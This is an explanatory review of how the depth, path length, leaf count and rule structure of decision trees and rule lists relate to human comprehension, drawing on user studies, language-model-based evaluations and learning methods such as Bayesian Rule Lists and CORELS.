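In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed text of a fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a certain input. They wanted a score that would work for any type of model, and objected that tree depth would not. A linear regression, for example, has no depth.

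The language model answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly for a linear regression and 66 per cent for a tree with eight leaves. In the human results, by contrast, trees were well ahead of logistic regression. One possible reason for the difference is that multiplying decimals is easier for a language model than for a person. Another is that some of the questions used data generated by a linear formula, which suits a linear regression. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what people can understand.

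Depth had a large effect in an April 2026 experiment that tested prediction from examples rather than tracing a tree. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden decision trees of depth 1 to 4. An AI agent was given ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The agent used one language model to propose a rule that would explain the ten examples and another to apply the rule to the new inputs.

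The table shows the agent's accuracy when it had only the ten examples, for hidden models that were not trained to explain themselves. The last column is the calculated share of inputs that belong to leaves none of the ten examples reached. Assuming all leaves are equally likely, this share is (1 − 1/2^d)^10 for a tree of depth d.

| Depth | Leaves | Accuracy | Inputs in unseen leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
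| 1 | 2 | 94.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 83.9% | 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 64.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 16 | 57.2% | 52% |

At depth 4, the agent scored slightly below the 59.0 per cent achieved by simply copying the answer of the most similar example. The best tool for inspecting the hidden models' internals raised the agent's accuracy at every depth, but accuracy with the tool still fell from 96.6 per cent at depth 1 to 60.8 per cent at depth 4.

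The agent never saw the tree, and it could not learn much about 16 leaves from ten examples. Even an agent that knew every test in a tree of depth 4, and only had to learn the answer at each leaf, would have to guess for about half of the inputs and would be right roughly 74 per cent of the time. Accuracy improved with more examples. The steep fall therefore does not mean that AI agents lose track after three or four tests.

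The numbers of relevant features and tests also grow with depth from one row to the next. Zhong and colleagues used full trees in which every path tests the same features, so a tree of depth 1 has one relevant feature and one test, while a tree of depth 4 has four relevant features and 15 tests. A one-sided tree of depth 4 has only five leaves. If each of its tests settled half of the cases that reached it, ten examples would leave about 11 per cent of inputs in unseen leaves, compared with 52 per cent for the full tree of the same depth.

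## Does depth, path length or the number of leaves best predict difficulty?

The best predictor depends on what the reader is doing. In a survey by Piltaver and colleagues, which used trees that classified animals, people took longer to answer a question about a tree when they had to follow a longer path. When they judged a whole tree, their ratings followed the number of leaves much more closely than the depth. The survey also avoids a weakness in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, where the people with the longest paths were probably also looking at the largest diagrams.

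### Six tasks with animal trees

The trees sorted 101 animals into seven classes, using attributes such as whether an animal has feathers or lays eggs. The 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths from 2 to 7. The researchers combined attributes to give some of these trees questions with three or four possible answers. For example, "aquatic" and "breathes" became one question with three answers: aquatic and breathing, aquatic and not breathing, or living on land.

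Sixty-nine researchers, staff and students in computing took part. The full survey had 98 questions in six tasks, but 17 people did only the first.

| Task | What people did | Questions | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Worked out the tree's answer for one animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to give a different answer | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
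| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found a property that is unusual for a class | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |
| Rate | Rated how easy a tree was to comprehend | 11 | – | – |
| Compare | Said which of two trees was easier to comprehend | 8 | – | – |

In the first four tasks, Piltaver and colleagues varied the *question depth*, which is the depth of the deepest leaf someone needs to answer the question. For a classifying question, this is the animal's path length. In the six-leaf animal tree from the first section, the question depth is 3 for classifying a crow and 4 for classifying a trout. Checking the statement that molluscs have no backbone has a question depth of 2, because the mollusc leaf is below two tests. The tree's own depth is 4 for all three questions.

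This design can change path length without changing the size of the tree. The researchers compared the same person's answers to questions one step apart in depth, while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches at each question fixed.

### Longer paths take more time

In the classifying task, going one step deeper made people take significantly longer to answer in 13 of 18 tests and rate the question as significantly more difficult in 16 of 18. If question depth made no difference, about one test in 18 would reach significance by chance.

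Extra leaves also slowed people down and made questions seem harder, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the effect appeared only when the question was not trivial. Someone who reaches an answer after one test has little reason to look at the rest of the tree. So for a single prediction, path length predicts effort better than the number of leaves does.

Piltaver and colleagues found no effect of question depth on accuracy in the classifying task, but their survey could hardly have detected one. People gave only about 50 wrong answers out of 2,070, an average of fewer than two per question. The researchers compared pairs of questions with McNemar's test, which considers only the people who got one question right and the other wrong. Even without a correction for multiple tests, an exact version needs at least six such people, all of whom did worse on the same question, to find a significant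 difference.

In the three harder tasks, accuracy fell consistently as question depth rose, but the fall was not statistically significant. These results are compatible with the clearer fall that Slack and colleagues found among people who made far more mistakes.

People may have done so much better in the animal survey for several reasons. Its participants were trained in computing and had to answer a practice question correctly before each task. Its trees also used familiar words instead of letters. Some participants may not have needed the tree, since anyone who sees that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" from general knowledge.

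In the explaining task, people had to click once for each level of question depth, so part of the extra time they took on deeper questions was spent clicking. This does not affect the classifying results, because that task, like the others, needed only one click.

The wording of a question mattered more than any property of the tree. People took longer to check negative statements than positive ones, and made more mistakes. Negation had a larger effect than an extra level of question depth, more leaves or more branches.

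### Ratings of whole trees follow the number of leaves

Near the end of the survey, 52 people rated each of the 11 trees on a five-level scale from very easy to very difficult to comprehend. Piltaver and colleagues then calculated how strongly the average ratings correlated with various counts. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise in a straight line with the count, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

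| Count | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Branches along a path, averaged over animals | 0.94 |
| Branches along a path, summed over leaves | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Sum of leaf depths | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branches at each question | 0.17 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 11 trees. By the usual calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.89 to 0.99 for the number of leaves and −0.05 to 0.87 for depth. Even the low end of the interval for leaves is a strong relation to rated difficulty, while depth could have a fairly strong relation or none at all.

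The comparison task supports the same conclusion. People saw two trees side by side and gave a score from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the trees were equally easy to comprehend. Over 90 per cent found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10, and the average score was 1.92 in favour of the smaller tree. But when both trees had 9 leaves and their depths were 2 and 4, the average was only 0.15. About a third of people saw no difference. Only 29 per cent saw more than a slight difference, and they were split roughly evenly over which tree was easier.

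Doubling the depth of the tree lengthened the average path to a leaf by only a third. Both trees had nine leaves and used questions with three answers, so each had four questions. In the shallow tree, the first question leads to the other three, and all nine leaves are at depth 2. For the deep tree to reach depth 4, its four questions must form a chain, with leaves at depths 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The average depth of a leaf is therefore 2 in the shallow tree and 24/9, or about 2.7, in the deep tree.

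These are the balanced and one-sided shapes from the first section, with three branches at each question instead of two. People rated them almost the same, even though their depths differ as much as possible for trees of this kind with nine leaves. But this was only one pair of trees, and a chain of 20 questions might well have seemed harder than a balanced tree of the same size.

### Does the leaf count also beat average path length?

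Depth has a low correlation with difficulty partly because the survey mixes trees with different numbers of answers per question. A tree whose questions have four answers can have up to 16 leaves at depth 2, while a yes-or-no tree of that depth can have only four. Depth is therefore a poorer guide to size in this survey than it would be among yes-or-no trees alone, where it might have predicted difficulty better.

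The same mixture accounts for the whole gap between leaf and node counts. A yes-or-no tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so in a collection of such trees the two counts would have the same correlation with difficulty. The results therefore give no reason to prefer leaves to nodes when measuring ordinary binary trees.

The second row of the table is more important because it is closely related to average path length. The measure in that row is the total number of branches at the questions on an animal's path, averaged over all the animals. In a yes-or-no tree, every question has two branches, so this measure is twice the average path length. Among such trees, the two measures would correlate equally well with difficulty.

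Average path length reached 0.94, compared with 0.97 for the number of leaves, but with only 11 trees that gap is too small to mean much. The ratings therefore support the number of leaves over depth, but not over average path length. The two tend to rise together as trees grow, so separating them would require trees in which they differ, such as long chains where most cases stop early.

### One path or every leaf

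The results for single questions and whole trees are consistent with each other because the two tasks use different amounts of the tree. A person can classify a crow by reading one path and ignoring the rest, but has to consider every leaf to judge the whole tree.

The rating scale encouraged people to think about the whole tree. Its description of one level included being able to remember the tree easily and explain it to someone else without looking at the figure. Both depend on how much there is to remember. If people had rated how quickly they could classify one animal, their ratings might have correlated with path length instead.

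The discovering task also supports this explanation. People had to find a property that is rare in a class, such as flightlessness among birds. They could not just follow one animal's path, because they first had to find where the tree separated the unusual birds from the rest. The number of leaves mattered more here than in the other three question tasks, but the task had only eight questions, about four trees built for it.

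Based on the results on question depth, Piltaver and colleagues suggest putting the most important information, and the rules for the most common cases, near the top of the tree and leaving deeper leaves for the rest. This shortens the average path without necessarily removing any leaves, so it should help people who use the tree one case at a time. It may help much less when someone is trying to learn the whole tree.

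### What the survey leaves open

The trees were all small, and on average people rated none of them difficult to understand. The results don't show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 11 leaves. It might level off once a tree is too large for anyone to take in, or people might give up.

The subject was also easy, since most of the attributes were yes-or-no facts about animals. Piltaver and colleagues say their findings still need confirming in areas that rely heavily on numbers, such as medicine. To follow a test such as "blood pressure is at most 137.5", a reader must compare two numbers and may not know why the threshold is there.

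Experience made a large difference even within this group. Data-mining experts answered 96 per cent of the explaining questions correctly, compared with 83 per cent for students. Experts scored 89 per cent in the discovering task and students 64 per cent. People with no training in computing might find the same trees much harder, and different features might make the trees hard for them.

The counts describe only a tree's structure, but people also cared about its appearance. Here are the average scores from the comparing task again, with some of the other pairs people saw.

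| Preferred version | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches on the left | Random order | 0.56 |

Replacing a plain-text tree with a diagram made a bigger difference than removing six leaves. People had used diagrams in the same style in the earlier tasks, which probably made them favour it. Still, two trees with identical counts can differ a lot in how easy they are to read.

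### Do other studies agree?

An earlier experiment also found that size matters, along with large differences between formats. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested business students who had never used any of the three formats. The students classified cases, checked statements and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent. Larger classifiers led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, according to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the paper that set out the design of the animal survey.

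The students did best on all three measures with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and give a prediction for each. In the kind of table favoured in the experiment, exactly one entry fits any case. A person looks for that entry instead of following a series of branches, so path length has no obvious equivalent in a table. The number of leaves corresponds to the number of entries. But a table can have as many entries as a tree with the same rules has leaves, and the count then doesn't explain why one is easier to use.

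Allahyari and Lavesson, also in 2011, asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning methods. The students generally found trees more understandable. Later papers describe the study's findings on size differently. The 2014 design paper says that larger trees were less understandable in some cases, while *An Evaluation of the Human Interpretability of Explanation* (2018) cites the study as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Both could be right, because the study used two datasets and found a negative relation between complexity and understandability for at least one of them. The 2014 paper also suggests that students may have rated some trees lower because the trees contradicted what they already knew, a reason unrelated to size.

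There is other evidence that people do not always want the smallest tree. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for recognising poisonous mushrooms. One asks only whether the mushroom has no odour, so its average path length is 1, while the other has an average path length of 6.1. The paper describes the second as more informative because it shows how combinations of features lead to a prediction. This is the researchers' opinion and was not tested on readers, but the first tree does seem to convey very little. With one test and two leaves, it is also the easiest possible tree by any of the counts, so a low count can predict that a tree is easy to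 use without predicting that anyone will learn much from it.

### Letting readers choose the tree

Lage and colleagues searched for a good tree more directly, using people's response times. (These experiments are separate from the rule-set work in the previous section.) They trained a pool of 500 trees for each dataset, with a minimum accuracy and a maximum depth between 1 and 7. A program chose a tree, and a group of machine-learning researchers worked out its predictions for eight cases. The program used their average time to choose the next tree. Over ten rounds, it found trees that people could trace faster.

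The program never saw any measure of interpretability apart from these times. But Lage and colleagues calculated four counts for each tree it tried:

- the average path length
- the average number of distinct features on a path
- the number of nodes
- the number of distinct features in the whole tree

On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On a dataset for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, it arrived at a tree with the fewest features. All the readers were working out single predictions, so the difference between following one path and understanding the whole tree cannot explain why the best measure changed.

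The number of features may matter partly because the researchers listed only the features that appeared in the tree, so a tree with fewer features gave people a shorter list to search at every test. Piltaver and colleagues always listed ten attributes, which removed this advantage. The shorter list does not explain why the number of features mattered more for incomes than for mushrooms.

The difference between the two datasets is weak evidence, because each search covered only a small part of the pool, used a small group of specialists, and might have led to a different tree from another starting point. The general improvement in speed is more convincing. Lage and colleagues checked whether practice could explain it by having one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became only about two seconds faster.

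They also used simulations to see what happens when a researcher optimises the wrong count. They treated one count as the true measure of interpretability, found the best tree by that measure, and checked how it ranked by each of the other counts. Sometimes it ranked very poorly. In further simulations, using the right count on a small sample of cases could identify good trees better than using the wrong one on all the cases.

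Lage and colleagues take this as a reason to ask people about a few examples instead of relying on a convenient count. The argument is sensible, but asking people is harder than the simulations suggest. The only noise in the simulations came from the choice of cases, whereas real readers also differ from one another. In a pilot study with people recruited online, these differences were so large that the search was not worthwhile.

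*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study, combines several properties of a tree instead of choosing one. The researchers used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. More rules gave people more knowledge but risked overloading them. Characteristics of the trees were correlated with how well people understood them, and the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict comprehension from the tree. They then used the model to choose trees for teaching people about Crohn's disease, and people's understanding and classification improved significantly.

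## What do rule lists show about counting tests?

Every rule list is also a decision tree, and usually a deep one for its size. Many rule lists would therefore score worse on depth than an ordinary branching tree, although the researchers who build them describe them as easy to read. Here is a list of five rules for the 100 imaginary animals from the first section. A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits.

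| Rule | Prediction | Tests used | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it gives milk | Mammal | 1 | 40 |
| Else if it has feathers | Bird | 2 | 20 |
| Else if it has six legs | Insect | 3 | 10 |
| Else if it has no backbone | Mollusc | 4 | 10 |
| Else if it has fins | Fish | 5 | 15 |
| Else | Reptile | 5 | 5 |

A rule list can be drawn as a tree by making each condition a test. A yes leads to a leaf with that rule's prediction, and a no leads to the next rule or, after the last rule, to a leaf with the default prediction. A list of m one-condition rules therefore becomes a chain of m tests with m + 1 leaves and depth m. The one-sided tree with eight leaves in the first section is such a chain, with seven rules and a default.

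Like the list, the branching animal tree has five tests and six leaves, but its depth is 4 and the list's is 5. The list has a slightly lower average, at (40·1 + 20·2 + 10·3 + 10·4 + 15·5 + 5·5)/100 = 2.5 tests per animal, compared with 2.6 for the tree.

The two classifiers give the same answer for real animals but not for every conceivable input. The list would classify an animal that gave milk and had no backbone as a mammal, while the tree would classify it as an insect or a mollusc.

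### Fast-and-frugal trees

Psychologists who study quick decisions, among them Laura Martignon and Gerd Gigerenzer, also arrived at this shape, which they call a *fast-and-frugal tree*. At least one of the two answers to each test leads to an exit, where the questioning ends, and both answers to the last test do. A tree with n tests, or *cues*, therefore has n + 1 exits and depth n, just like a list of n one-condition rules.

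In the 1990s, the physicians Lee Green and David Mehr designed a well-known rule list for deciding whether a patient with suspected heart trouble should go to a coronary care unit. If the electrocardiogram shows a particular change, the patient goes to the unit. If it does not, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. For the remaining patients, the decision depends on whether they have any of several other warning signs.

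Researchers in this field measure frugality by the mean number of cues used per decision, which is the same as average path length. Suppose the first cue settled 30 of 100 patients, the second settled another 30, and the third settled the remaining 40. The average would be (30·1 + 30·2 + 40·3)/100 = 2.1 cues, although the depth is 3. This measure suits a doctor in an emergency department who is deciding about one patient.

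The number of tests depends on what counts as one test, as it does in Shapiro's chess trees. For example, the third question in the coronary tree covers several warning signs, and a doctor has to rule out all of them before answering no.

### Rules with more than one condition

The one-condition list for animals relies on facts about animals. To match the branching tree on every possible input, a list needs some rules with two conditions:

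1. If it has a backbone and gives milk, it is a mammal.
2. Else if it has a backbone and feathers, it is a bird.
3. Else if it has a backbone and fins, it is a fish.
4. Else if it has a backbone, it is a reptile.
5. Else if it has six legs, it is an insect.

Anything else is a mollusc. No list of one-condition rules could classify the same way, because no single answer in the branching tree determines the class, and the list's first rule would need one that does.

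This list has five rules, like the first one, but eight conditions. The number of tests it takes depends on whether the reader remembers earlier answers. A reader who does checks for a backbone only once, while one who starts each rule afresh, and leaves it at the first condition that fails, checks for a backbone repeatedly.

| Animal | Starting each rule afresh | Remembering answers |
|---|---|---|
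| Mammal | 2 | 2 |
| Bird | 4 | 3 |
| Fish | 6 | 4 |
| Reptile | 7 | 4 |
| Insect | 5 | 2 |
| Mollusc | 5 | 2 |
| Average over the 100 animals | 3.85 | 2.6 |

The last column gives the path lengths of the branching tree. So the same classifier has five rules, eight conditions, a worst case of four or seven tests, and an average of 2.6 or 3.85.

The worst case grows faster when the rules share no attributes. A list of m rules with k conditions each can then need m × k tests, because a case may meet every condition of a rule except the last. For example, five rules with two conditions each can need ten tests.

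Changing the order of the tests does not always make a tree shallower. Suppose that all five rules predict yes, the default is no, and the ten conditions are about ten different attributes. Whatever order a tree tests them in, some case meets the first condition tested from each rule and fails the second. The prediction for that case cannot be determined until all ten conditions have been tested, so any tree that tests one attribute at a time has depth 10.

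The tree is also much larger than the list. Each rule can fail at either of its two conditions, and the tree must repeat the remaining rules after each failure. It therefore contains two copies of the second rule, four of the third, eight of the fourth and 16 of the fifth. If the reader tests the conditions in the order written, the tree has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 tests and 63 leaves, while the list has ten conditions on five lines.

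The depth can also be much smaller if one test may combine many attributes. *Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries* (2023) allows any test whose answer never changes from yes to no when another attribute becomes true. With such tests, a list of length k becomes a tree of depth log₂ k, rounded up. The tree finds the first rule that fits by repeatedly halving the list, and its first test is whether any rule in the first half fits. A list of length 100 then becomes a tree of depth 7, but the first test could require checking 50 rules.

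### From trees to lists

Converting a tree into a rule list is easier than the reverse. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, proved that any yes-or-no tree of depth k can be rewritten as a rule list with at most k conditions per rule. Each leaf that predicts yes becomes a rule made of the tests on the path to that leaf, and the default is no. No path has more than k tests, so no rule has more than k conditions. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because each case follows only one path and so fits at most one rule.

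The same method works for several classes if one class serves as the default. For the branching animal tree, with mollusc as the default, it gives five rules with 2, 3, 4, 4 and 2 conditions, or 15 in all. The five-rule list above makes the same predictions with just over half as many conditions, because its rules are applied in order.

A later result explains the saving using the *rank* of a tree, which *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes informally as the depth of the largest complete, balanced tree contained in it. A leaf has rank 0. A test has the higher of its two branches' ranks, or one more than their rank if they are equal. A one-sided tree has rank 1 however long it is. The branching animal tree has depth 4 but rank 2, because both answers to the backbone test lead to subtrees of rank 1.

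Avrim Blum observed in 1992 that any tree of rank r can be rewritten as a list with at most r conditions per rule, because such a tree always has a leaf within r tests of the root. At every test, at least one branch has a lower rank than the test, so following such branches from the root leads to a leaf in at most r steps. To build the list, one writes a rule for that leaf, deletes the leaf and the test just above it, and repeats with the smaller tree.

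In the animal tree, the mammal leaf comes first, with two conditions. Deleting the milk test then moves the bird leaf up, so it also needs only two. The fish leaf follows, then the reptile and insect leaves with one condition each. This gives the list of eight conditions above.

The number of conditions per rule therefore reflects how much a tree branches, while depth also counts how long its chains are. This is why the converse of Rivest's theorem is false. For example, a list of n one-condition rules could predict yes if the first attribute is present, else yes if the second is present, and so on, with no as the default. If a case has none of the attributes, adding any one of them would change the prediction from no to yes. A tree has to test all n attributes before it can predict no, so its depth is at least n, although no rule in the list has more than one condition.

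*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) argues from Rivest's theorem that rule lists can express more than trees of the same size, so they allow more compact and therefore more interpretable models. But "size" here means the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a list's longest rule, and it leaves out the number of rules. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, and Rivest's construction could turn it into 32 rules of six conditions each, which is not compact. Lists may often be shorter in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

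### Sentences with a fixed number of clauses

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) applies a similar comparison to classifiers short enough to say aloud. The paper is about firms that may have to explain to customers why only some of them received a discount. Zhang's classifiers are sentences such as "target a customer if she lives in Chicago and has not bought in the last thirty days". Each sentence joins clauses with "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), and any clause can be negative.

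Zhang proves that a sentence of ℓ clauses can always become a tree of depth ℓ. The first clause is a tree with one test. Each further clause, D, adds one level:

- For "and D", put a test of D at every leaf that predicts yes, and keep the yes only if D is true.
- For "or D", put a test of D at every leaf that predicts no, and change the no to yes if D is true.
- For "exclusive or D", put a test of D at every leaf, and reverse the prediction if D is true.

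A sentence with five clauses joined by "and" gives a one-sided tree with six leaves. A sentence with five clauses joined by "exclusive or" gives a full tree with 32 leaves. Both trees have depth 5, but the second sentence is hard to work with in conversation because it is true when an odd number of its clauses are true.

The reverse conversion fails because a tree can have different tests on different branches. A tree of depth 2 can contain three different tests, but a rule list with two clauses can contain only two. A tree of depth 5 can contain 31.

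Zhang mainly considers sentences of at most five clauses, a limit drawn from research on how people explain things to each other. Zhang thinks long rule lists and large trees can be transparent and complete, but that a sales representative could not explain them in conversation. Being explainable in conversation is a stricter standard than simulatability, because a customer could easily trace one case through a long list and still be unable to repeat the policy to anyone else.

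### How learning methods keep lists short

Designers of methods for learning rule lists have to decide which kind of length to discourage. Bayesian Rule Lists, the method in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), discourages both long lists and long rules. It first collects candidate rules that apply to enough cases and have few conditions. It then selects and orders some of these rules, looking for lists that fit the data well and are plausible under a prior, a set of probabilities fixed before seeing the data.

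The prior probability that a list has m rules is proportional to λ^m/m!, where λ is roughly the length the researcher expects. A second setting, η, does the same for the number of conditions in a rule. With λ = 3, a length of three rules is about 4.4 times as probable as a length of six. The penalty on any particular six-rule list is much larger, because the probability of that length is divided among a vast number of lists.

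Letham and colleagues used these settings to predict strokes among 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They set λ to 3 and η to 1, and allowed at most two conditions per rule. One of the resulting lists follows.

| Rule | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Else if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Else if transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
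| Else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| Else if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Else if 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Else | 8.7% |

The list has six rules and eight conditions. Drawn as a tree that skips age questions already settled by earlier answers, it has 12 leaves and depth 6. No shallower tree makes the same predictions, because for a 75-year-old patient with none of the five medical attributes, a change in any of them or in age could change the predicted risk, so a tree has to test all six. Nemecek and colleagues' depth cap of 4 would exclude this list but allow a tree with 16 leaves.

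Letham and colleagues call the list interpretable because it has few rules, its rules have few conditions, and each prediction comes with a reason. They compare it with CHADS₂, a score that doctors already use, which adds up points for five risk factors. Their lists were about as complex as CHADS₂ and predicted strokes better. On the usual measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the lists scored 0.756, CHADS₂ 0.721 and CART trees 0.704. The comparison with CHADS₂ is reasonable evidence that doctors could apply the list, but weaker evidence that they would understand how its rules interact.

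A *falling rule list* must order its rules so that the estimated risk never rises from one to the next. The stroke list nearly meets this constraint, but its risk rises from 15.8 to 16.0 per cent and later from 4.6 to 8.7 per cent. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) minimises a weighted sum of missed cases and false alarms, plus a fixed penalty for each rule.

Listing the patients in most danger first appeals to doctors because someone looking for those patients can stop reading early. But this order may increase the average number of tests, because when most patients are at low risk, most of them reach the bottom of the list. Putting the most common cases first would require fewer tests for a typical patient but would no longer sort patients by urgency.

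CORELS, the method in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), minimises the share of training cases a rule list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty per rule. If the penalty is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. CORELS searches through orderings of ready-made rules and discards groups of lists once it proves that none of them beats the best list so far. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it generally found an optimal list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

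That proof covers only the stated sum of error and rule count, for the given candidate rules. It does not show that the list is the easiest accurate one to read. A rule with two conditions adds as much to the rule count as a rule with one, and a rule that applies to nearly everyone adds as much in fifth place as in first.

When each rule has one condition, the number of rules equals the depth, so a penalty per rule is a penalty on depth. But the same depth means something different for a rule list than for a full tree, because the list is a chain with far fewer leaves to read.

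### The hidden cost of order

Each "else" in a rule list limits the next rule to cases that the earlier rules did not cover. Letham and colleagues also give a short list for predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Adult men had a 21 per cent chance; otherwise, third-class passengers had 44 per cent; otherwise, first-class passengers had 96 per cent; and everyone else had 88 per cent. The researchers explain that the list predicts a passenger was more likely to die than survive because the passenger was in third class. But the third-class rule applies only to women and children. Men get 21 per cent in any class, so anyone who reads "first class, 96 per cent" on its own will badly misjudge the chances of men in first class.

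A later rule in a list applies only if every earlier rule has failed, so its full meaning includes those failures. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) make this their main objection to lists in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. They propose rule sets instead, where each rule can be read on its own. They also change how to measure a rule's length in a list, counting the conditions of every earlier rule as well as its own. In a set, they count only the rule's own conditions. If every rule has k conditions, the average rule length in a list of m rules is k(m + 1)/2.

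This count can reverse a comparison. Lakkaraju and colleagues show a rule list and a rule set for diagnosing diseases, both learned from the same data. The list is shorter, with six rules and 10 conditions compared with the set's seven rules and 18 conditions. But by their count, the average rule has 6.7 conditions in the list and 2.6 in the set.

Their results for the full medical dataset show a similar contrast, with an average of 8.46 conditions per rule for an 11-rule Bayesian list and 3.17 for a 12-rule set. These figures need some caution, because the same results give 8.60 for a 32-rule list from another method. Their formula would give 16.5 for that list even if each rule had only one condition, so at least that figure must have been calculated another way.

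The hidden conditions are sometimes unavoidable. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) gives an extreme example, a classifier that outputs yes if either the first of n attributes is present or all the others are, but not both. A list can express this with at most two conditions per rule. An unordered set of rules for yes needs at least one rule with n conditions, and so does a set of rules for no. Lists and sets can express the same classifiers, as Lakkaraju and colleagues say, but the set may need much longer rules.

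### Can people describe what a list does?

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their objection on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a rule set or a Bayesian rule list, both learned from the medical data, and answered 12 questions. For two, the student described in writing the patients the model would diagnose with a certain disease. The other ten were true-or-false questions about whether a few facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

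| Task | Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a class | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| | Average time | 113 s | 397 s |
| | Average words | 31 | 121 |
| True or false | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| | Average time | 28 s | 36 s |

The descriptions differed greatly. Students with the list often ignored the earlier rules or described one disease in terms of another. For example, one student answered that a patient without lung cancer is likely to have depression.

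The times and word counts for descriptions include only correct answers. Two judges agreed on about 84 of the 94 descriptions, and the researchers discarded the rest. If the two groups were about the same size, the list's times and word counts come from about seven descriptions. The 17 per cent accuracy figure is therefore more reliable than the 397-second time.

These tasks were, by design, hard to do with a list, because describing a class means collecting every rule that predicts it and working out what the earlier rules exclude. No question asked students to classify a fully described patient, which is the task that path length measures. A list has an advantage in that task, because the reader can stop at the first rule that fits. With a set, a reader who finds a rule that fits must still check that no rule for another disease fits too.

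The printed rule set diagnoses lung cancer in smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and diabetes in smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker could easily fit both rules. The prediction would depend on which rule scored better on the training data, and the printed set does not include those scores. Lakkaraju and colleagues choose rules that overlap as little as possible, but the tie-breaker or the default still decided 14 to 22 per cent of cases across their datasets.

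### Trees against lists and sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues remark that people consider lists more interpretable than general trees because lists have a simpler structure. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found evidence against this in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. To explain complex models, they approximated them with simple ones and asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about the simple models.

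The students compared two models of diabetes risk, a tree of 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and a much smaller rule list. They answered five questions on tasks such as classifying a patient and finding the group of patients for whom smoking made a difference. They answered more accurately with the tree, despite its size (p = 0.02).

The largest reported gap between the list and the tree was on a question about order. Only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65 per cent of students recognised this, compared with 91 per cent who answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. The tree's branch for those patients leaves out everything irrelevant to them, whereas a reader of the list has to work out that none of them can get past the third line. Bastani and colleagues give another example, in which age appears in the first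 and sixth rules. To see how age affects the prediction, a reader also has to think through the four rules in between.

This result counts against judging by size alone, but it does not separate the effects of structure and layout. The tree was a diagram, while the list was text laid out like a computer program. Piltaver and colleagues found that people strongly preferred a diagram of a tree to a plain-text version. The questions also had different answer options for the two models, and the models made different predictions.

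In the second part of the experiment, the models controlled a cart with a pole balanced on it. The students compared a 15-node tree with a rule set, using three questions. Two were about symmetry, such as whether the action depended on the cart's position, and the third was about what the model would do in a given state. Accuracy was equal or higher with the tree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

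Neither experiment showed people the same classifier in two forms. Since a list of one-condition rules is a one-sided tree, researchers could draw it as a diagram for one group and print it as text for another. Every count of tests would be the same for both, so any difference in accuracy between the groups would come from the presentation.

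## Does a long path mean that a prediction needs many reasons?

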